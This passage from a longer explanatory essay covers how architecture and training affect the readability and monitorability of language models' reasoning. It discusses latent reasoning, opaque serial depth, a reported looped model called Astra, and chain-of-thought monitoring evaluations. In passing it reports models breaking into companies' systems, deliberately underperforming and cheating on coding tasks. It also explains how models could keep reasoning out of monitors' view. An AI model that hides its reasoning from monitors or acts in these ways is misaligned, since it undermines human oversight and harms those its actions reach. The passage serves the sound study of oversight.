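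These experiments fit the weak form of the argument better than the strong form. Side-channel models trained only for accuracy often stop depending on their concepts, sometimes without any gain in accuracy. When researchers add a specific property to the training objective, they can usually recover much of that property with little loss of accuracy, but they don't recover the others. Training models to answer well after all their concepts are corrected did not make partial corrections safe, and neither property guarantees that the concepts explain the answer.

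### Why interpretability researchers made these changes

Researchers who added side channels and embeddings knew they were loosening the bottleneck, but they wanted to avoid what had happened to earlier concept models. Koh and colleagues recall that researchers had built such models to recognise faces and animals by 2009, and that ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. A readable model that is much less accurate than its rivals may have no users, so giving up part of the bottleneck could seem better than losing all of it.

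This case is therefore a poor example of the third premise, that developers select for performance alone. The people who modified concept bottlenecks understood what the design lacked and added a part to supply it, which is closer to deliberate design. They could still misjudge the result, because they knew why a side channel would help but not how heavily a trained model would rely on it. Zabounidis and colleagues published their tests three years after the original design, and Debot and Marra followed with their score two years later.

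The case is more worrying because even researchers who specialise in interpretability gave up some of it for accuracy, and a product team under commercial pressure has less reason to preserve it. But specialists are also unusually likely to notice the damage and repair it, as several of these groups did. A product team might make the same changes and never run the test with another photo's concepts.

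Concept bottlenecks are therefore better evidence for the fourth premise, that useful changes tend to reduce interpretability, than for the premises about how other developers behave. The studies hold the data fixed and change one part of the design at a time, so they can isolate the effect of a side channel. But they mostly use small image networks and a few standard datasets, and the people who modified the design came from the field that produced it. Guide Labs' language model Steerling, which also has a residual, is a rare case of a company building on the same idea at a larger scale.

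## What happens when architectures let models reason without writing?

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from named concepts, and a transformer similarly does long reasoning in text that people can read. Transformers work this way because of how information moves between their layers, not because anyone designed them to help overseers, so developers can weaken this property with a change they make for speed or accuracy.

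### Why a standard transformer has to write

Suppose a model has 100 layers. Each layer can use internal results for earlier tokens, but only results from lower layers, so information moves up through the layers or forward along the text. Only the token the model outputs passes from layer 100 back to layer 1.

The number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass. For example, a puzzle might start with a number and apply 500 rules in turn, each depending on the previous result. If every rule takes at least one layer, a single pass through 100 layers can't finish the puzzle. The model has to write down an intermediate result and start again from layer 1 with that result as input.

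Some long tasks don't require a model to write out intermediate steps. Adding 500 numbers takes 499 additions, but a network can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in nine rounds. Transformers are good at such parallel work, so they need writing mainly for steps that have to happen in order.

A token also carries little information. One of the models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token can carry about 17 bits. Inside the same model, the vector for each token has 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each come to almost 33,000 bits. Developers who want a model to reason faster therefore have a reason to look for a channel that carries more information than text.

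### Two ways around the text

The most direct way to let a model reason without writing is to feed the vector from its last layer back into its first layer in place of the next token. Researchers at Meta tried this in 2024 with Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut can repeat this step several times before it goes back to writing. Reasoning carried out over several steps in a model's internal numbers is called latent reasoning.

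To train Coconut, Hao and colleagues started with GPT-2, a small model, and examples of written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with vectors a few at a time. On school maths problems, Coconut got 34.1% right with about 8 steps per problem (counting both tokens and vectors), while the same model reasoning in text got 42.9% right with 25. On logic puzzles that require searching through many possible routes, Coconut got 97.0% right with about 14 steps, and the text version got 77.5% right with about 49. The researchers thought a vector could keep several possible next steps open at once, whereas reasoning in text commits the model to one.

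A team that looked only at accuracy would have kept Coconut for the puzzles and rejected it for the maths, while one that also cared about cost might have kept it for both. Wherever a team used Coconut, people would no longer have had a written record of the steps.

Recurrent depth is a milder change, in which the model still writes every token but runs some of its layers several times before each one. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built an eight-layer model of this kind. Two layers run once at the start, four repeat in the middle, and two run once at the end. Repeating the middle four 32 times gives 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation per token. The model gets the depth of a much larger network without the extra weights. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, described the commercial appeal as better performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

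The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka traces the idea from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to recent models such as ByteDance's Ouro, in an essay that the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) translated as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*.

### Opaque serial depth

Both changes let a model compute for longer before it has to write, and opaque serial depth measures how much longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each with one or two numbers as input, and mark the points where the circuit produces something readable, usually a token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Without the size limit, a huge table listing the right output for every input would make any model look shallow.

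Using layers as the unit gives a rough version of the measure. The table shows the results for a 100-layer model that takes 10,000 steps to reach an answer.

| Design | Longest run without readable text |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100 layers |
| All layers run twice for each token | 200 layers |
| Recurrent layers carry a state from each token to the next | about 10,100 layers |
| Last layer's vector replaces the token at every step | up to 1,000,000 layers |
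| Unreadable memory that the model keeps between queries | no fixed limit |

In a standard model, the count of reasoning steps done without writing restarts at every token, so thinking for longer doesn't raise it. With recurrent layers, a path of computation can go up through 100 layers and forward across 10,000 tokens, but it can't return to a lower layer. If the model instead feeds its final vector back into the first layer at each step, the path passes through all 100 layers at each of the 10,000 steps.

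The full calculation counts operations inside each layer. A neuron with four inputs needs one step to multiply them by their weights in parallel, two steps to add the products in pairs, and one step to apply the activation function, so it adds four to the depth. By this count, the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models is at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the version of the measure by Sheffield and colleagues. It approximates the depth of a standard transformer as

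layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17),

where the width is the number of values in each token's vector and both logarithms are rounded up. With 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of about a million tokens, this gives 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100. Running the layers twice adds 9,300, and feeding vectors back for 10,000 steps brings the total to 93 million.

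Among openly available models that reason in text, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000, and the figure had hardly grown in recent years. Developers had been getting more computation by letting models write more. The doubled model in this example would have a depth of 18,600, more than any model Redwood found. But looping doesn't have to increase depth. If a developer replaced 120 separate layers with 60 layers that run twice, the depth would stay about the same.

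Other popular changes can raise or lower depth. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so developers can add weights without adding layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a 28-layer model of this type with 91 billion weights, but 11,268 for a Gemma model with 12 billion. This design, adopted for efficiency, probably leaves a model more dependent on writing. By contrast, Redwood found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has unusually high depth for its number of layers because it uses a component that carries an internal state forward, which Redwood considered somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored high, but Redwood attributed that to a flaw in the measure, which counted long chains of operations that involve very little computation.

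The measure also depends on what counts as readable. Coconut's vectors might be easy to translate into words, which would make its opaque depth much lower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the supposedly readable part. Redwood more simply counts tokens as readable if the model originally learned them by imitating human text, even if later training has garbled what it writes.

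### The Astra case

On 1 September 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, the model it was about to release. Its source, one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, said the technique improved the model's performance and also meant that it would reveal less of its thinking. The report added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

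Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with a string of expletives. The project had published a scenario in which AI companies abandon readable reasoning in 2027.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post that collects much of the debate, gives Greenblatt's reasons. He thought Astra probably still depended on its chain of thought, though less than earlier models. He mainly feared that OpenAI would scale up the opaque part until the model reasoned almost entirely in vectors. He had recently helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of several companies, including Hugging Face. The investigators relied heavily on what the models wrote to themselves, and they would have had much less evidence if the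 models had reasoned in vectors.

Alex Mallen, another researcher quoted in the post, thought the change would be hard to reverse. If groups of AI agents learned to communicate in vectors because it was more efficient, a company would have to give up a lot to make them go back to words. That would make the argument's fifth premise, that nobody restores lost interpretability, more likely to be true.

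Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models "kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 came out in 2023, before OpenAI's models wrote long chains of thought.

His statement rules out anything like Coconut on a large scale, because feeding vectors back for even ten steps would multiply the depth by ten. If it is correct, Astra still has to write when a task needs a long series of steps. But his statement would still allow a doubling of depth, which Redwood considers equivalent to years of growth in ordinary models. Outsiders also can't convert the ratio into an actual depth without knowing GPT-4's.

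Some critics softened their view after the reply. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but still saw the start of a race to the bottom and asked Pachocki to help set an industry standard. A researcher who posts as xuan had argued from the beginning that looping was much like stacking more layers. Xuan would have been alarmed only if Astra ran the equivalent of about 100 full passes before each token, and doubted that anyone could train such a model.

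OpenAI did not confirm the report's central claim. Hashim noted that Pachocki hadn't denied using recurrence, and said that when he asked OpenAI for details, the company referred him to Pachocki's post. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats a small amount of looping as established, but the OpenAI staff it quotes mention only depth or unspecified architecture changes, or deny that Astra reasons entirely in vectors. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

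OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the longer document about the model's safety called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

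The loss was uneven. Monitors that see only Astra's actions worked better than they had on earlier models. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said monitors that read both actions and reasoning still worked reliably in practice. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that had asked developers to preserve and report monitorability. Korbak co-wrote it too. The public got figures on how far Astra's monitorability had fallen, but learned of the possible change in architecture only through a leak.

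### How much can models do without writing?

A model's depth limits how much reasoning it could do without writing. Researchers measure how much it can actually do by giving it problems and preventing it from writing intermediate steps.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. They used 43 sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and general knowledge, and estimated how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would take to answer each question. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate as this human time increased, and recorded the human time at which the success rate was 50%.

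For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. The figure had doubled every 373 days on average, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. If the central trend continued, models would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

The human times are uncertain. The team measured some and took others from published data, but the rest are estimates by another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. As a check, the team also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve it. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that required about 1,500 tokens from o3-mini, and this figure had doubled every 437 days. The two measures of difficulty give similar trends.

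With written reasoning, the length of software tasks that models can complete doubled about every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the later gains came from reasoning in text. In those years, the change that most improved performance also gave overseers more to read, which counts against the argument's fourth premise.

Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test. That is probably too short to work out a complicated long-term plan. Their figures show what models could do without writing, though some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The figures may also be too low, because a model trained to reason in text may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once.

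On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published findings from several months of tests. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, AISI gave models maths problems and allowed no written working. Astra could solve problems that would take a strong maths-competition student about 40 minutes, while none of the earlier models tested got beyond problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

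AISI and Ward and colleagues used different problems and different people, so their minutes are not equivalent, but the jump from 6 to 40 minutes is very large on either scale. It amounts to 2.7 doublings, which would take almost three years at the average rate that Ward and colleagues found, and 15 months at the fastest rate in their interval.

Part of the jump may be an error. In September, AISI put Astra's figure at about 30 minutes and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training. AISI also had limited time to test the model.

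AISI also tested whether models could leave certain content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, these tests don't measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

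### What OpenAI found over a model's life

A model can become harder to monitor at several stages of development. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) tried to separate these stages, using two abilities as stand-ins for monitorability. One was how well a model performs with no chain of thought. The other was controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains or looks like. Overseers want both to be low, because a model that is good at either could keep relevant reasoning out of the text.

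Controllability had already risen sharply. In the tests OpenAI published with Astra, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in only 1.7% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of them, and Astra in 60.9%.

The November study found different causes for the two abilities. Performance without a chain of thought improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity after the first stage of training, meaning that the model predicted text better. Controllability could rise with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI called both stand-ins imperfect but concluded that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

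Draganover compiled further evidence on perplexity from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic had released, and found that it was closely linked to what models could later do without writing. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Draganover estimates that an internal OpenAI model with no visible reasoning can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with a range from 15 to 50 minutes. The summary also gives a forecast of hour-long tasks by 2027 if the trend continues. Ward and colleagues' trend would not have reached 25 minutes until 2030, although the tests differ.

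Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, which development teams already try to lower. The link with perplexity is therefore direct evidence that r in the selection formula is negative for monitorability. A team that selected only for lower loss would make its models less dependent on writing even if it never changed the architecture.

### Can overseers read latent reasoning another way?

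All these measurements assume that an overseer loses something when reasoning moves out of the text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026) tested that assumption by comparing models that reason in text with models that replace the text with a few vectors. The questions included hints, such as an accidentally leaked answer or a belief stated by the user. A monitor had to work out whether the model had relied on the hint without admitting it.

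For the latent models, the monitor could instead look for patterns in the model's activations or translate the vectors back into text. The researchers found that the monitor's success depended more on the task and on how much access it had to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. One relevant property of the task was how much the correct answer limits the reasoning that can support it. A sum, for example, has few plausible derivations, while a model can usually find some justification for any answer to a question of opinion.

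Written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer. If a model takes an answer from a hint and then writes a plausible derivation, a monitor learns very little about where the answer came from, even though every word is readable. Latent reasoning is not always opaque, either. A monitor that can examine the model's activations may do as well on a model that reasons without writing as on one that writes.

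The result doesn't extend easily to the cases that worried Greenblatt. Relying on a hint is a simple behaviour that researchers can define in advance, whereas an investigator reconstructing what a group of agents did over several days may not know what to look for. The latent models also used only a few vectors, and a model that fed vectors back thousands of times could do far more between stretches of readable text.

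Moving from text to vectors also limits who can monitor a model. Anyone with a transcript, including outside investigators, can read a chain of thought, but only people with access to the model itself can study its activations. The developer therefore replaces a design people can read directly with after-the-fact interpretability methods, which work best for its own staff. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI was not yet using such methods to monitor Astra, though the company said it was investigating them.

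### Architecture or stronger models?

OpenAI's staff attributed Astra's lower monitorability mainly to its greater ability. Korbak cited "a jump in intelligence" and said the company did not believe that architectural changes or direct training pressure on the chain of thought had caused the drop. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki listed several causes, including better pretraining, which makes models much smarter even without written reasoning. Pachocki also wrote that models had become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and that their reasoning had become more mixed with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise.

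Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubted that looping was the cause. In his view, a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. He compared two models from the previous generation. GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer tokens.

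His explanation fits the shorter chains of thought, but shorter chains can still make models harder to oversee. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that models are easier to monitor when they think for longer, and that a small model thinking for longer is easier to monitor than a large one that reaches the same performance quickly. Length also can't explain all of the decline, because Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most lengths of output, according to The Stack.

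The main evidence for another cause is the size of the jump, from 6 to 40 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* guessed that Astra's general ability should have let it solve problems of 5 to 9 minutes without writing. Even 9 minutes would account for only about a fifth of the jump, counted in doublings. The post called the remainder "dark matter" and listed several possible sources, including recurrent depth, changes to training, and accidental pressure on the chain of thought.

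Draganover's post uses perplexity to estimate how well a model should work without writing. OpenAI had fitted its trend line to data that included Astra, so Astra appeared close to it. When Draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, according to Barlark. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 above on another. Astra's ability to work without writing had therefore grown by much more than would be expected from its perplexity.

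That points to something besides better text prediction, and looping would be consistent with that. Redwood also thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause, though it stresses that the cause is unclear. But Astra differed from earlier models in many ways. A trend fitted to a few related models can also change for reasons unrelated to architecture, so the number of standard deviations makes the case look stronger than it is.

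The two explanations overlap. A looped model may predict text better because it computes for longer on each token. The architecture would then be responsible for some of the ability that comes with lower perplexity, and a comparison at equal perplexity would miss that effect. To separate the two, a developer could train a looped and an ordinary model on the same data, first with equal computing power and then until they reached the same perplexity, and test both without a chain of thought. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but outsiders still can't say how much the architecture contributed to Astra's ability.

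*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that everyone should hope OpenAI is wrong about what made the model hard to monitor. If looping is responsible, a developer can stop using it and accept a less efficient model. But if the difficulty comes with better prediction of text, leaving the architecture alone won't prevent it, and avoiding it would mean giving up much of what makes each new model better than the last.

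## What does training for results do to readable reasoning?

Training can change what a model writes while it reasons, even if the architecture stays the same. In 2023, AI safety researchers disagreed about how this would affect agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as planning, searching the web and running code.

### The 2023 dispute about language agents

Many agents at the time were programs wrapped around a language model. The program asked the model for a plan, saved it as text, and included it in later requests along with a record of what had happened since. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini called these systems language agents and thought they would make AI much safer. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town where a language model controlled every resident. Each resident had a file of goals, observations and plans in plain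 English. One resident, Sam Moore, spent a day asking for votes, and anyone could find the reason in his file, which listed running in a local election as a goal.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accepted that nobody could read the network that produced a language agent's plans, but they pointed out that people explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires without reading neurons. A language agent keeps its beliefs and desires as sentences, and the program makes it act on them. An overseer, perhaps a weaker AI system, could therefore find a dangerous plan and stop it. They estimated that language agents made a catastrophe from loss of control about ten times less likely.

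Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also thought such agents were good for safety. He believed language models did useful work mostly by imitating the steps of human thought and combining them in ways people could follow. He guessed that training whole agents on their results would add little.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He pointed out that Auto-GPT, a well-known agent of this type, did not work, and he knew of almost no task where dividing the work among several model calls beat one good prompt. Another commenter cited Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well and did worse when its designers removed parts of the surrounding program. Habryka called this a good example, but he still expected a company like OpenAI to rely mainly on training. His best guess was that the fastest way to build agents was to train them end to end, rewarding the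 whole agent for completing complicated tasks. He thought these agents would be hard to audit, because their chains of thought would reflect their reasoning less and less and the code they wrote along the way would become less readable.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also conceded that if language agents performed worse than agents trained by reinforcement learning, developers would have an incentive to invest in reinforcement learning agents. But they expected language agents to win because they could plan well, were easy to use and could explain themselves to customers.

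Developers have since combined the two approaches. An agent in 2026 still relies on a surrounding program to supply tools and store text, but its model has usually been trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* describes such reinforcement learning as a standard part of training language models.

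Training a model on agent tasks weakens one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's arguments. They thought the model inside an agent was unlikely to pursue secret goals of its own, partly because it would not know that it was steering an agent, and partly because its weights would not change while the agent operated. During such training, however, the model can learn how its outputs affect the results, and its weights change accordingly.

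Habryka was right about the method, and Christiano greatly underestimated how much it would improve performance. But Christiano also predicted that the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in text would keep growing, and Ward and colleagues found that it did. He expected agents trained on results to keep using steps that people could follow, at least superficially. Whether they do depends on what this training rewards.

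### What an outcome reward leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines an outcome reward as

R(x, y) = 1 if a checker finds that y is a correct answer to question x, and 0 otherwise.

The chain of thought does not appear in this formula. A process reward, by contrast, adds up a score for each step of the reasoning. It gives the model more detailed feedback, but reliable step scores are harder to collect, and a model can exploit flaws in the scores.

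*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used outcome rewards to train a reasoning model. For each question, the model writes 16 attempts. The training program then gives each attempt a value,

A = (its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct attempts more likely, including those in the chains of thought, and makes the tokens in the wrong attempts less likely.

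A correct attempt gets 1.73 whether its reasoning is in clear English, switches between languages or skips steps. By the selection formula, training therefore favours clear reasoning only if clear attempts are correct more often. The model starts out writing readably because it first learned to write from human text.

Developers often penalize a model slightly during training for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the newest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over a run of 10,400 steps, so the penalty could slow a change in writing style but not prevent it.

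### DeepSeek's reward for using one language

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, rewarding it only for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. The team left out the usual examples of human reasoning because it suspected they would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

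The chains of thought also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. A reader could therefore see more of the model's checking and backtracking. But the text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

For the next model, R1, the team collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and trained the model on those first. During reinforcement learning, it then added a language reward:

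words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

If the target language is English and 180 of 200 words are in English, the reward is 0.9. The training program adds this reward to the one for the answer.

DeepSeek tested the language reward by training a smaller model, with seven billion weights, with and without it. The model's language became less and less consistent during training without the reward, but stayed consistent with it. The reward left maths performance about the same and made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read.

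This comparison is good evidence that training for results can make reasoning less readable, because the two runs differed only in the language reward. It also suggests that preventing this particular loss requires little sacrifice. But the reward only counts words, so a model can get the full reward for fluent English that leaves out the step an overseer needs.

R1's other changes make the total cost harder to judge. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the paper, give scores for successive stages:

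| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school maths olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The final model, R1, beat R1-Zero on AIME and coding but scored about nine points lower on the olympiad and four points lower on science. Guo and colleagues attribute the low scores in the second column to the small number of examples. The later stages also taught R1 to write, chat and follow instructions, so the scores do not show how much of the remaining gap comes from making the reasoning readable.

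DeepSeek's choice counts against the argument's third and fifth premises, because a developer competing with the leading laboratories saw that its model's reasoning had become less readable and gave up some performance to fix it. But DeepSeek acted because users could see the problem, and users are much less likely to notice when readable reasoning leaves something out.

### Does the language drift in other models?

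OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its chain of thought. In the comments on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, researchers debated whether training for results had caused this.

One participant, who had worked on a study of o3's reasoning, argued that words drift from their usual meanings whenever training doesn't reward the model for keeping them. The participant said o3's vocabulary had already drifted before its safety training, and the long repetitions appeared only afterwards. Other participants thought o3 was unusual. They found that models such as Gemini, Qwen and Kimi write much more ordinary English, although some of these are more capable than o3. Even R1-Zero seemed easier to read. They suspected that o3's language came from a poor starting point or faults in its training. Developers often begin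 training a new model on an older model's reasoning, so later OpenAI models could have inherited o3's habits.

The evidence does not settle whether training for results makes reasoning less readable, because most companies do not reveal whether they trained their models to write readable reasoning. A clear chain of thought could mean that training for results does no harm or that the developer repaired the damage. One participant objected that if hidden repairs can explain every readable model, no observation could count against the drift theory.

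Participants also cited tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, in which 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts. That share is small, but it is 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentence, so a monitor that can read both languages might miss little information. Strange wording and missing information are separate problems, so researchers have to measure monitorability directly.

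### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, developed 13 evaluations at OpenAI for this purpose. In each one, another model reads the chain of thought and tries to detect some property of the first model's behaviour. The score is

share of real cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it leaves alone.

A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and leaves 80% of the others alone scores 0.72. One that tosses a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

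In some evaluations, the researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether the addition influenced the answer. Others use maths and physics problems that have only a few known solutions, and the monitor looks for one of those solutions in the reasoning. Still others use impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating.

In the hint evaluations, a model may choose the hinted answer by chance. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the times the model picked that option with the hint. A monitor gets the full score for detecting real cases if it flags at least 71% of those choices.

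This standard can be lenient. In one of the researchers' examples, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted answer the same 85% of the time. The hint then accounts for 80/85, or 94%, of those choices, but a monitor could miss a quarter of them and still receive a full score.

Guan and colleagues ran the evaluations at successive points during the reinforcement learning of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. On average, monitorability rose considerably at the start of both runs and then stayed fairly steady, except for a marked fall in the middle of the Codex run. Monitorability mostly rose and fell with the length of the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale of late 2025 did not materially reduce monitorability.

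Average scores can hide losses on particular tests. During o3's training, monitorability fell notably on three simple evaluations. In two, the model had probably begun to think for less time. The third tested whether models deliberately underperform. The model had almost stopped doing so, which left the monitor little to detect and made the score unreliable.

These were only two training runs. OpenAI made both the models and the monitor, so the monitor may have been unusually good at reading the models' style. OpenAI also warned that much longer training could have a different effect.

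Training for results could help or harm the readability of a model's reasoning. Training favors reasoning that helps the model get the right answer, so useful steps should stay in the text. But length limits reward the model for compressing its reasoning, and rewards for the final answer can influence the style of the reasoning before it. The model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards. Random variation in training could also gradually change the model's language.

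### Training data, length and difficulty

OpenAI's two runs combined many influences. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, separated some of them by training two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, on different kinds of tasks. The reward depended only on correct answers and the required format. The team then tested monitorability with hints, using the same kind of score as OpenAI. These are the average changes for the two models:

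| Training tasks | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

As in OpenAI's runs, monitorability rose early and then changed less. The early column uses the best result in that period, which may make the gains look larger than they were. The averages also hide some losses. For example, training the larger model on science made it much less monitorable on coding questions.

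Instruction-following tasks, which reward a model for obeying stated constraints, helped most at first. They also helped when the team added them after training on everything else, raising the larger model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57. Longer training might explain part of the gain, since the models with this extra stage trained for 1,200 steps in total and the others for 800.

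Xiong and colleagues found that the relationship between ability and monitorability varied by model and domain. In the smaller model, the two rose together in maths but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. In the larger model, they moved in opposite directions in maths and together in code. So r in the selection formula was positive in some settings and negative in others, and a developer could not infer one score from the other.

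Longer reasoning did not always improve monitorability either. The team trained the smaller model on the same maths problems with different limits on response length. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved performance but lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29, so developers who compared only performance would have chosen the less monitorable version.

OpenAI found that letting a finished model think for longer makes it easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues instead varied how long a model could write during training. They suggest that a generous limit lets the model develop rambling or repetitive habits, while a tighter one encourages it to write only what is useful. They tested only one very small model, so the effect may not appear in larger ones.

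The difficulty of the training problems mattered more. Average monitorability was 0.39 after training on problems the model usually solved, and 0.21 after training on problems it usually failed. Correct answers were rare on the hard problems, so training had few successes to reinforce, and the model didn't improve much or settle into consistent ways of reasoning.

Even the gains in monitorability may not mean that a model relies more on its reasoning. Monitorability tended to be higher when the model's answers drew more on the prompt and less on the chain of thought, judging by its attention, a measure of which earlier tokens it uses. A model could therefore mention a hint in its reasoning while taking the answer straight from the prompt. As a check, Xiong and colleagues altered the end of a chain of thought and looked at whether the answer changed with it. In the larger model, the answer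 changed more often in versions that scored well on the hint tests, but the smaller model's results were mixed.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tests the same link by measuring how much the tokens in the chain of thought affect the answer and whether a checker who sees only the reasoning can reach a single clear answer. As the title indicates, outcome rewards do not guarantee that the reasoning has an important effect on the answer or that a checker can verify it.

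### Larger models and the monitorability tax

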